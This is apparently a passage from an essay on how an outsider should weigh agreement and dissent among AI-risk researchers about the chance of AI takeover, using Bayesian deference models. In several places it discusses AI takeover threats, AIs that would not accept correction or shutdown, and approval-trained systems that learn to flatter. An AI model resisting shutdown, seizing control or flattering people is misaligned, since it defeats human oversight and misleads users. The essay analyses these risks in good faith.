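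But MIRI no longer rests its case on a sudden jump. Max Harms, an alignment researcher there, says the core argument of the 2025 book doesn't depend on how fast AI takes off. Shah had called his expectation of gradual progress his biggest disagreement with more pessimistic researchers. If Harms is right, that expectation doesn't rebut the book's core argument. Shah gave further reasons for optimism when he debated Yudkowsky in November 2021. He thought partial safety measures could hold until AI was considerably more intelligent, training might produce good enough goals without much special effort, and people would coordinate to avoid some of the riskiest projects. He held that AI systems were "not overwhelmingly likely to be unsafe".

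### Richard Ngo

In 2023 Ngo sketched his own estimates in a comment on Christiano's. He gave 24% to an AI takeover, 31% to doom of any kind and 36% to things going well, and left 33% for futures that didn't fit his categories. Like Christiano, he thought many people would live reasonable lives after about half of the takeovers he could imagine. He noticed that his numbers resembled Christiano's, but took this mainly as a sign that such numbers aren't very informative, so outsiders should be careful about treating the match as confirmation.

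Ngo and Yudkowsky disagree about what makes an AI dangerous. Yudkowsky thinks any system able to save the world must be good at foreseeing obstacles and finding ways around them, and that this ability is lethal unless the system has the right aims. Ngo suggested that an AI might help with alignment research without making long-term plans, or might describe a plan and leave people to carry it out. Yudkowsky compared the first idea to asking for "nonwet water" because he thought research good enough to matter would itself require dangerous abilities. He also thought a plan too complicated for people to understand could kill them even if they carried it out themselves.

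Ngo then asked whether Yudkowsky's idea of this kind of planning was precise enough to predict anything. He compared the idea to the financier George Soros's theory of reflexivity, which believers can see at work almost anywhere. If Yudkowsky couldn't explain the idea fully, Ngo wanted to see a striking prediction made in advance. Yudkowsky answered that the idea was less like Newton's theory of gravity than like probability theory, which nobody rejects for failing to predict a planet.

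This is a fair reply, but Ngo's request still matters for judging how independent MIRI's researchers are. If an expert as well informed as Ngo can't get a clear statement of the idea, a colleague who accepts it may be relying partly on Yudkowsky's judgement. Or the colleague may have understood something Ngo missed, and an outsider can't easily tell which is true.

### Where the 2021 conversations moved people

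MIRI published the Ngo debate as part of a series of conversations from late 2021. In the last one, Shah and Yudkowsky spent two days looking for the source of their disagreement. Yudkowsky had a theory about why other people were more hopeful than he was. He said they described their hopes abstractly because any concrete version would be either too weak to help or too dangerous to use. He challenged Shah to say what a safe AI that helped with alignment research would actually do.

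Shah gave three examples. An AI could label the parts of another network in plain language, rewrite the network as readable code, or search for situations in which it would misbehave. Yudkowsky replied that researchers would then have better evidence that their systems were planning to kill them, but still no way to fix the systems. Shah accepted that these tools were far from a complete solution but thought they would reduce the risk significantly. He stayed optimistic after giving concrete examples, so vagueness doesn't fully explain his optimism.

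Shah in turn granted that people would be in trouble if alignment was as hard as Yudkowsky believed and no agreement already restrained developers. The two then narrowed the dispute to whether an AI trained to behave well on tasks where it was too weak to do harm would still behave well once it became powerful. Shah saw no strong reason to expect either outcome. Yudkowsky expected the AI to keep its skill at planning but not its "corrigibility", meaning the disposition to let people correct it or switch it off even when they have built it wrongly.

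Shah changed his mind about some things. He had thought MIRI and Christiano meant different things by corrigibility, but decided they wanted the same behaviour for different reasons. He also agreed that a machine of the kind Russell proposes, which learns what people want, wouldn't always let them switch it off. Ngo largely sided with Yudkowsky against Shah on that proposal, so the optimists weren't simply supporting one another. Shah still didn't accept that such training was almost sure to fail, and Soares doubted that Shah had yet understood which problems worried Yudkowsky.

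Yudkowsky and Christiano had discussed the speed of AI progress that September, and that didn't settle much either. Nine months later Christiano wrote that, after their discussion of sharp gains in capability, he still thought Yudkowsky "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". In the laboratory experiments, people who saw one another's answers quickly converged, but these researchers exchanged tens of thousands of words and largely kept their opinions. Contact with Yudkowsky therefore doesn't by itself make a person adopt his view.

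### Reviews of the 2025 book

Reviewers who already knew the field, including admirers of Yudkowsky and Soares's book such as Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz, mostly accepted that AI was dangerous but were less certain of disaster than Yudkowsky and Soares. The philosopher Will MacAskill, who has worked on existential risk for years, puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40%, and prefers many partial measures to a single drastic one.

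One critical review, by a philosophy blogger, is useful because it gives a probability for each step. The blogger thought there was a 90% chance that people would build superintelligent agents, a 30% chance that ordinary training would fail to align them, and a 30% chance that better methods would fail too. He then gave a 40% chance that people wouldn't shut the AI down after a near miss, and an 80% chance that it could defeat humanity. Multiplying these gives

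0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026

or 2.6%. He called a risk of that size insane to accept. The step on which he differs most from MIRI is the second, since he expects that training an AI to behave well will probably make it good.

In a long reply, Harms said he doesn't think present systems are aligned at all. He thinks they look friendly mostly because they are too weak to do much damage, and that training on human approval can teach a system to flatter people. He also accused the blogger of what Yudkowsky calls the multiple stage fallacy, in which someone makes almost any outcome look unlikely by listing many stages and giving each a middling probability. Splitting up a risk can also make an outcome look likely. If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in each of the next hundred years, the total risk is 63%.

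The multiplication is sound if each probability takes the earlier failures into account, as the blogger said his did, but the result is very sensitive to small changes. If each of the two alignment steps had a 60% chance of failure, the answer would be 10%. That could easily happen, because whatever made ordinary training fail might also defeat better methods. The list may also leave out routes to disaster, and the blogger gave misuse of AI a separate 8%. MIRI's view is just as sensitive. To reach 90% through five steps like these, someone would have to give each step about 98% on average, or believe there are many other ways to fail.

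The exchange improved both texts, but the two sides still disagreed. The blogger corrected some mistakes, and Harms admitted that much of one section might fail because he had read a technical term too literally.

### MIRI's failures as evidence

Harms also wrote that a non-expert who finishes the book as pessimistic as its authors is probably making an error, because no single book on a controversial subject should leave a reader extremely confident. He said the authors' confidence came from many years of looking for solutions and finding none. So a member of MIRI's own staff doesn't think the published case justifies near-certainty for an ordinary reader.

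The value of MIRI's agreement therefore depends partly on what those failures prove. Yudkowsky cites one of them in his conversation with Shah. MIRI had tried to give a mathematical description of an AI that would let people switch it off but wouldn't try to make them do so. MIRI failed, and so did outsiders who came to its workshops. Yudkowsky took this as a reason to think that corrigibility goes against the nature of a capable AI.

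Christiano thinks MIRI's failure to solve alignment is weak evidence that the problem can't be solved in time. He points out that society has put very little effort into alignment, and that MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established sciences routinely solve. Suppose an outsider thinks alignment is equally likely to be solvable or unsolvable in time, and that MIRI had a 95% chance of failing if it is unsolvable. If a group of MIRI's size would also have failed 80% of the time on a solvable problem, MIRI's failure should raise her probability that alignment is unsolvable from 50% to 54%, but if such a group would have failed 30% of the time, her probability should rise to 76%.

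MIRI's researchers know much more than she does about how hard they tried and why each attempt failed. But they worked together on problems that the same few people chose, so their failures are largely one shared piece of evidence.

### An experiment in structured disagreement

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, tested whether a better way to argue would resolve this disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports the results. The institute brought together 22 people for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The concerned participants were experts on AI or its risks, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

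After weeks of reading and discussion, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group had moved much towards the other. The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found would, in expectation, narrow the gap by only about one percentage point out of twenty.

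The institute traced the disagreement more to the groups' views about the longer term and how to reason than to their expectations for 2030. The sceptics gave more weight to how slowly the world usually changes and wanted stronger evidence for an extraordinary claim. The institute found little sign that the groups disagreed because they had misunderstood each other or hadn't tried hard enough. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were surprisingly close, with medians of 40% and 30% for AI causing extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being.

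The study tested the weak claim more than the strong one, because even the concerned group's median estimate was only 20%. It still suggests that thoughtful people can understand an argument about AI risk and disagree about how much such arguments should change their views.

Recent polls of alignment researchers don't measure how many hold the strong claim. In 2026, for example, the research group CaML polled a panel of 15 on subjects such as AI suffering, safety tests and interpretability.

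### Whether the dissenters share a mistake

The dissenters might all be wrong for the same reasons, just as MIRI's researchers might. Shah's newsletter covered four optimists whom AI Impacts had interviewed, including himself and Christiano. They broadly agreed that sudden jumps in AI progress were unlikely, that the safety problem would be easier to solve later and that the machine-learning community would try to solve it. AI Impacts had chosen them because they were optimistic, so their agreement is as much a result of selection as any agreement at MIRI. If AI does advance suddenly, several of them will have made the same mistake.

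Some also had an incentive to be optimistic, since Christiano and Ngo both worked at OpenAI. But the timing is hard to explain by money alone. Shah gave his 10% estimate before he joined DeepMind, and Christiano wrote his reply to Yudkowsky after he left OpenAI. Ngo has since left OpenAI too, and the podcast Manifold describes him as an independent researcher. People who wanted to reassure an employer would also be unlikely to publish an estimate of a 22% chance of an AI takeover.

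Social pressure can also discourage dissent. After Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a mathematics graduate student who was moving into alignment research wrote a private list of objections. When Christiano's reply appeared, the student found that the two lists shared eleven points. Because the student wrote them before seeing Christiano's, they are better evidence than eleven points from someone who agreed after reading his reply. The student had kept the list private mainly because a proper post would take a lot of work, but also for fear of looking like an arrogant newcomer. Yudkowsky was dismayed and asked why anyone would keep such a list private. Several people answered that his harsh manner discouraged criticism. An outsider who relies on what people publish will probably miss some of the dissent.

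### Two readings of the agreement that remains

The dissenters may make MIRI's agreement more informative. Goldman's slavish follower adds no evidence because he was certain to agree. Christiano, Shah and Ngo show that people who knew the same arguments could reject the strong claim, so perhaps MIRI's researchers could have too. Alternatively, people who reject the strong claim may work somewhere else, so that the researchers at MIRI agree because those who disagreed went elsewhere.

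The first reading probably fits researchers who joined MIRI before its leaders lost hope, since they could have stayed at 50% as the leaders' estimates rose. The second probably fits people who joined once MIRI was campaigning on the strong claim.

The outsider can avoid part of this problem by choosing a group for what its members know, without regard to where they work. Suppose she finds three well-informed people who endorse the strong claim and three who reject it. She thinks that such a person would endorse it with probability 0.5 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. Each endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 2.5 and each rejection a ratio of 0.625. Starting from 10%, she should move as follows:

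| What she counts | Her credence afterwards |
|---|---|
| Only the three who endorse it, as independent opinions | 63% |
| All six, as independent opinions | 30% |
| Each side as a single opinion | 15% |

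## How reliable the common source is, and how far to update

When the outsider counted each side as a single opinion, she assumed that the people behind them were equally good judges. MIRI's opinion comes largely from Yudkowsky, so she should ask how reliable his judgement is before she asks how many followers he has. Nobody can yet check what he says about superintelligence, but he has been forecasting technology since the 1990s, and some of those forecasts can now be checked.

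### Garfinkel's case against special deference

Ben Garfinkel wrote most of *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* after Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" post had alarmed many readers. He thought it alarmed them largely because of who wrote it, since it contained little new argument. Garfinkel takes the danger seriously, and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage. But he argued that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's risk estimates more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time.

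Garfinkel's clearest example is Yudkowsky's early view of nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom. In an essay last revised in 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that it would arrive "no later than 2010". He thought that people were virtually certain to misuse it, that it would be powerful enough to destroy the planet, and that the best hope was to build a superintelligence first. As Garfinkel understands it, these beliefs were a large part of the reason for founding the institute that became MIRI. Then, as now, Yudkowsky was far more confident than almost anyone else that a new technology would soon kill everybody.

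The second example is about AI itself. In 2001 Yudkowsky's institute guessed that its own AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. It planned a new programming language, Flare, for building this AI. By 2005 Yudkowsky was writing that a few brilliant people using his theory of intelligence might be enough to build it. Garfinkel knew of no significant later work that built on these designs.

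In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson about how advanced AI would arrive. He pictured a small team with some deep insights working in a basement and writing an AI clever enough to reprogram itself, which then improves very rapidly. His reasons included that the human genome fits in less than a gigabyte, and that humans are far more capable than chimpanzees even though the two species' brains have mostly the same design. Hanson thought that computing power and accumulated content (roughly, data) would matter more. When Hanson asked about economic output growing by twenty orders of magnitude in a week, Yudkowsky said that this didn't sound right except perhaps at the very end. He suggested some years of work to reach a critical point, then growth of a hundredfold to a millionfold before the AI had nanotechnology, and more afterwards. Garfinkel thought a prediction that extreme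 needed much stronger reasons.

Garfinkel added some later cases in which he thought Yudkowsky had overrated an argument, including the coherence argument. Yudkowsky recalls putting the risk at around 50% in the early 2010s. Garfinkel thinks the case for it still had important gaps at that time.

Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and said that a full review would surely give a better impression of Yudkowsky. He thought the selection was fair because many readers already respected Yudkowsky highly, and because Yudkowsky often draws attention to the predictions he got right. But the selection limits what an outsider can infer about how often Yudkowsky becomes convinced of a disaster that isn't coming. To estimate that, she needs to know about the technologies that didn't alarm him as well as the one that wrongly did.

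Suppose someone thinks the common source would endorse the strong claim with probability 75% if it were true, but can't decide whether his false-alarm rate is 25% or 75%. If she thinks the two rates are equally likely, his endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 0.75/0.5 = 1.5. If she then learns of one false alarm, about nanotechnology, the higher rate becomes three times as likely as the lower one and the ratio falls to 1.2. If she also learns of two technologies that he examined and correctly judged harmless, which a list of his mistakes would leave out, the ratio rises to 2.

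### Replies and concessions

In the long discussion that followed the post, Gwern Branwen, a writer who had followed Yudkowsky's work since about 2003, thought Garfinkel had ignored the most important prediction. Hardly anyone took the danger of AI seriously in the 1990s, and by 2022 whole organisations worked on it. Branwen argued that if Garfinkel counted it against Yudkowsky that some researchers had become less extreme than he was, he should also credit Yudkowsky for how many had moved towards his view in the first place.

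Garfinkel replied with an analogy. Suppose that in 2020 someone had put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war within five years at 50%. After Russia invaded Ukraine, most people would have raised their own estimates, but to figures much closer to zero than to 50%. That person noticed something others had missed, but 50% was probably too high. This seems right. For an outsider, Yudkowsky's early concern is a good reason to trust him on the weak claim, because the people who followed him mostly moved to that claim, but it is much less of a reason to accept near-certainty.

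Yudkowsky also wasn't the only early source. Another commenter found a 1998 mailing-list exchange in which he argued for letting a superintelligence choose its own morality. Nick Bostrom answered that a system could be highly intelligent without any motive to act morally. That is now one of MIRI's main premises, and on this evidence Yudkowsky heard it from Bostrom before accepting it.

Other critics of Garfinkel's post on the Effective Altruism Forum thought its selection of examples was unfair. One compared the nanotechnology example to digging up somebody's school essays, and said he could write a more damaging post about any other leading figure in effective altruism. Yudkowsky tells readers on his website to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person, and the 2001 forecast was labelled "only a guess". Garfinkel answered that few 20-year-olds conclude that a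 technology will soon kill everyone and then devote years to preventing it. He also hadn't found anywhere that Yudkowsky explained what he had learned about forecasting from the nanotechnology mistake. Yudkowsky has since mocked his 1999 predictions in print, but he dismisses as an "Argument From Reckless Youth" the use of them to discredit his later views.

Richard Ngo, who doesn't accept the strong claim, objected for a different reason. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought readers should correct for this and then listen to him more than to almost anyone else. People who never make bold claims have no mixed record, partly because they never had the early insights. Some people also publish estimates that already include other people's views, which makes them look better calibrated than someone who reports only his own.

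Ngo gave a rough calculation. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% confident in the key claims behind his research and Ngo gives them 10%. Someone might assume that Yudkowsky is overconfident by a factor of two, give the corrected figure of 45% about a third of the weight (Ngo used 30%), and leave the rest with Ngo's 10%:

0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.205

The result is about 20%, so even someone who corrects Yudkowsky's view and then gives it generous weight ends up much closer to Ngo's estimate than to Yudkowsky's.

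Ngo doubted that the exact probability mattered much, since the value of deferring to someone lies mainly in learning which ideas to take seriously. Rohin Shah disagreed. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, preventing another extinction risk, such as an engineered pandemic, makes a difference in only one case in 10,000, compared with half of cases if the probability is 50%. Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky's real figure was nearer 95%, which would still make it one case in twenty. An outsider choosing between a ban on AI development and stricter testing also needs to know roughly how high the risk is, so Shah's argument is stronger for her purposes.

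Some commenters brought up Yudkowsky's writing on physics. He has called the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event really happens, an obvious fact. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was broadly right about the physics but wrong to compare the case for many worlds with the case for the Earth going round the Sun. Nobody can score this as a forecast, but it fits Ngo's description of Yudkowsky as someone whose opinions usually point in a sensible direction and who holds them too firmly.

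Garfinkel later conceded that his main conclusion, about how much people should defer, was "importantly under-supported" because he had not weighed the bad predictions against Yudkowsky's long study of the subject. He also thought he should have explained how he found the examples, which were the first that came to mind after he read old papers and mailing lists.

He still held that the record suggested a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He added that pioneers aren't always the best judges of their own ideas, because they may be attached to them and may have been early by being more confident than the evidence allowed. Someone who starts out dismissive and is later persuaded has at least shown that he can change his mind. But as one commenter pointed out, the two clear failures come from the very beginning of Yudkowsky's career. The later examples all depend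 on disputes that the field hasn't settled, so they are weak evidence that the bias lasted.

### How the forecasts have fared

Both early forecasts were wrong. The nanotechnology Yudkowsky expected by 2010 did not arrive, and no AI had surpassed humans by 2020.

The debate with Hanson is harder to judge. AI developers have needed enormous amounts of computing power and data, as Hanson expected, and nobody has built a powerful AI in a basement. Christiano thought Hanson did better on whether progress would be gradual and spread across many groups, but that his predictions about when AI would arrive looked bad. Hanson had also praised Cyc, a project to build AI by writing common-sense facts by hand, which Garfinkel considers a dead end. Gwern thought Yudkowsky did better overall, because very simple and general methods, which take a few dozen lines of code, have replaced the specialised systems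 that Hanson favoured. Both readings are defensible, since neither man described anything much like today's systems.

Yudkowsky did better than Christiano on at least one newer forecast. In 2022 Christiano published the probabilities they had each given to an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. His own was below 8% and Yudkowsky's was at least 16%. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported scores at gold-medal level. This favours Yudkowsky's view of AI progress over Christiano's by a likelihood ratio of about 2, though both had thought the event unlikely.

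None of these forecasts tests whether a superintelligence would kill people. They suggest that he saw early that AI would matter enormously, was badly wrong about dates and mechanisms when he was young, and has probably stayed too confident. An outsider could reasonably think him somewhat better than chance on the strong claim, or a good deal better, but she can't get a precise figure from a record like this.

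### An illustrative estimate

She can still work out how much depends on that figure. The numbers below are assumptions chosen to show how the calculation works, and nobody has measured them.

Suppose the outsider starts with a credence of 5% in the strong claim, or odds of 1 to 19. She thinks there is a 75% chance Yudkowsky would endorse it if it were true and a 25% chance if it were false, so his endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 3. Her odds become 3 to 19, and her credence rises to 13.6%.

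Nineteen followers also endorse the claim. Each of them copies Yudkowsky with probability c. Otherwise he judges the matter for himself, independently of everyone else, and is as reliable as Yudkowsky. If the claim is true, a follower therefore agrees with probability c + 0.75(1−c), and if it is false, with probability c + 0.25(1−c). His agreement has a likelihood ratio of

(c + 0.75(1−c)) / (c + 0.25(1−c))

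and the outsider multiplies her odds by this number nineteen times.

| Chance that a follower copies (c) | Ratio for one follower | Ratio for all nineteen | Her credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 13.6% |
| 0.95 | 1.03 | 1.6 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 2.7 | 30% |
| 0.8 | 1.12 | 8.3 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | about 600 | 99% |
| 0 | 3 | over a billion | over 99.9% |

If the followers always copy, they are Goldman's slavish disciples, and her probability stays at 13.6%. But if each has just a one-in-five chance of thinking for himself, she should consider the claim more likely true than false. One such follower barely changes her estimate, but the followers' likelihood ratios multiply, so nineteen of them raise her odds more than eightfold.

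The nineteen followers' agreement is informative because at least one of them would probably have dissented if Yudkowsky had been wrong. With c at 0.8, each follower has a 5% chance of dissenting if the claim is true and a 15% chance if it is false. The chance that none of them dissents is then 38% if the claim is true and under 5% if it is false.

Learning which followers judged independently would help her even more. If she were sure that two of them had, their agreement would raise her estimate from 13.6% to 59%, slightly higher than the agreement of all nineteen does when each copies 80% of the time. On average, nearly four of the nineteen would have judged independently, but she doesn't know which ones, and the lack of dissent suggests that there were fewer than usual.

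### What removes the gain

The 57% assumes that she knows c. Suppose instead that she thinks it equally likely that all the followers always copy and that they all copy 80% of the time. Her answer should then be 17%, much closer to the 13.6% for followers who always copy than to 57%. Followers who always copy are certain to be unanimous, while followers who sometimes think for themselves usually aren't. Seeing nineteen people agree therefore tells her more about the group than about AI, and should make her about 92% sure that they were all always copying.

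The model also assumes that followers who judge for themselves do so independently of one another, which is hard to believe of people who read the same essays. Suppose instead that everyone who doesn't copy works through the same argument and reaches the same verdict, which is right 75% of the time. With c at 0.8, the outsider should then raise her probability only to 31%. She can't go above 32%, however independent of Yudkowsky the followers become and however many of them there are, because she has only two opinions to go on, his and the one they share. At c = 0.95 the change makes almost no difference, since on average only one follower in the group would be judging for himself anyway.

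Selection can remove the gain completely. If MIRI employs only people who agree, like the hypothetical institute that hired only believers, each follower's agreement has a ratio of 1 whatever the value of c, and her credence returns to 13.6%. Weaker selection still removes most of the gain. Suppose c is 0.8, four in five dissenters leave, and someone who agrees replaces each of them. The chance that a dissenter holds any given post falls to 1% if the claim is true and 3% if it is false, and her credence ends up at 19% instead of 57%.

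In the discussion under *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, one commenter urged readers to remember Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, who had come to the field much later than Yudkowsky and held very similar views. Another replied that this was little independent evidence, because someone who disagreed would have been unlikely to get the job. The first answered that he was citing Soares as one of the most able researchers in the field and that the job was irrelevant. Both can be right, because Soares's agreement counts if the outsider picked him for his ability before learning his view. But she would have picked Christiano and Shah on the same basis, so their disagreement counts too.

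She can partly correct for the selection by looking for the people who left. In this model, someone who copies never dissents, so any dissent must come from independent judgement. Each dissenter therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1/3, which is as strong as Yudkowsky's own opinion but in the opposite direction. With c at 0.8, adding three former colleagues who had rejected the claim to the nineteen who accept it would lower her credence from 57% to just under 5%, about where she began.

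### Other starting points

Her answer also depends heavily on her prior and on how reliable she thinks Yudkowsky and his followers are. The table shows the same calculation with nineteen followers and no selection.

| Prior | Reliability | c = 1 | c = 0.95 | c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 1.5% | 1.8% | 3.4% |
| 1% | 75% | 2.9% | 4.7% | 20% |
| 1% | 90% | 8.3% | 17% | 73% |
| 5% | 60% | 7.3% | 8.8% | 16% |
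| 5% | 75% | 13.6% | 20% | 57% |
| 5% | 90% | 32% | 51% | 93% |
| 20% | 60% | 27% | 31% | 47% |
| 20% | 75% | 43% | 55% | 86% |
| 20% | 90% | 69% | 83% | 98.5% |

Reliability matters for both Yudkowsky and every follower who thinks for himself, so Garfinkel's argument is useful even though it is about one man. If his examples persuade the outsider to lower her estimate of reliability from 75% to 60%, then with a prior of 5% and c at 0.8, her answer drops from 57% to 16%. At a reliability of 50%, she would stay at her prior no matter how many followers agreed with Yudkowsky.

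The table also shows how two sensible people can react to the same group so differently without either making an arithmetic mistake. Someone who starts at 20%, trusts Yudkowsky and thinks his colleagues are fairly independent will end up almost convinced, while someone who starts at 1% and thinks they mostly copy him will hardly move. The shared-argument version of the model is probably closest to MIRI's situation. With a prior of 5% and a reliability of 75%, it gives a probability between 13.6% and 32%, towards the lower end if dissenters tend to leave. This range doesn't account for the views of anyone outside the group.

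### Two experts and a jar of marbles

The copying model assumes that the outsider should treat the same opinions differently depending on how the people who hold them are related. *Mixing Expert Opinion* (Weatherson 2021) shows that this is true even with only two experts, both perfectly rational.

An urn holds 25 white marbles and 25 black ones. Carmen picks one at random, marks it with invisible ink, and puts it in a jar with nine others from the urn. She asks two experts, Ivy and Zack, how likely it is that the marked marble is white. She shows the jar to Ivy, who can't tell which marble is marked. Seven of the ten are white, so Ivy says 70%. Carmen then shows a jar to Zack, who also says 70%. A listener hears both answers but never sees the marbles.

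In Weatherson's first example, Carmen returns the nine unmarked marbles to the urn before Zack's turn and draws nine new ones. The two experts then have separate evidence, and the listener should combine their answers, y and z, as

yz / (yz + (1−y)(1−z))

which gives 84%. He should be more confident than either expert, because each of them knows only half of what he can work out.

In the second example, Carmen replaces only some of the nine marbles, and the listener knows how many. If she replaces none, Zack has seen the same jar as Ivy and his answer adds nothing, so the listener stays at 70%. As she replaces more, the right answer rises almost linearly towards 84%.

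In the third case, one expert sees a jar of twenty marbles and gives an answer rounded to the nearest 10%. Carmen then removes ten unmarked marbles and shows the rest to a second expert. The first expert therefore knows everything the second knows and more, but the listener isn't told which expert is which.

| What the experts say | Separate evidence | About half the evidence shared | One knows more than the other |
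|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 70% | 84% | 77% | 70% |
| 60% and 80% | 86% | 78% | 80% |

Weatherson computed the figures in the last column exactly, while those for half-shared evidence come from his approximation. No rule that uses only the two answers, such as averaging them, can be right in every column.

The same reasoning applies to the outsider. Suppose she hears two opinions, each of which would take her from 5% to 13.6% on its own. Under Weatherson's general formula, which allows for her prior, the two together should take her to 32% if they rest on separate evidence, but only to 13.6% if they rest on the same evidence.

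When one expert says 60% and the other 80%, and one of them knows more, the listener should side almost entirely with the expert who said 80%. Weatherson calls this Thrasymachus' Principle, a name he takes from the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein. The reasoning is that whoever has moved furthest from the starting point probably has the stronger evidence. This holds only for experts whose confidence matches their evidence. A supporter of MIRI might use the principle to argue that the outsider should follow Yudkowsky over Christiano, because Yudkowsky has the more extreme view and has thought about the problem for longer. But if Garfinkel and Ngo are right that Yudkowsky is systematically overconfident, his extreme number may reflect his temperament as much as what he knows.

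Weatherson limits his examples to small groups. He notes that the number of facts a listener needs about how the experts are connected roughly doubles with each added expert, reaching about a million for twenty people. The copying model can use a single number only because it assumes that every follower is connected to Yudkowsky in the same way and to no other follower.

He also leaves open what to do about experts who know each other's opinions and still disagree. In models like his, rational experts who learn each other's credences must end up agreeing, as the mathematician Robert Aumann showed in 1976. Yudkowsky and Christiano have known each other's views for years and still disagree. Weatherson suspects that nobody can rationally be disposed to defer to two such people at once. If so, an outsider who would have adopted either man's estimate on hearing it alone can't rationally keep trusting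 both that much once she learns that each has considered the other's view and kept his own.
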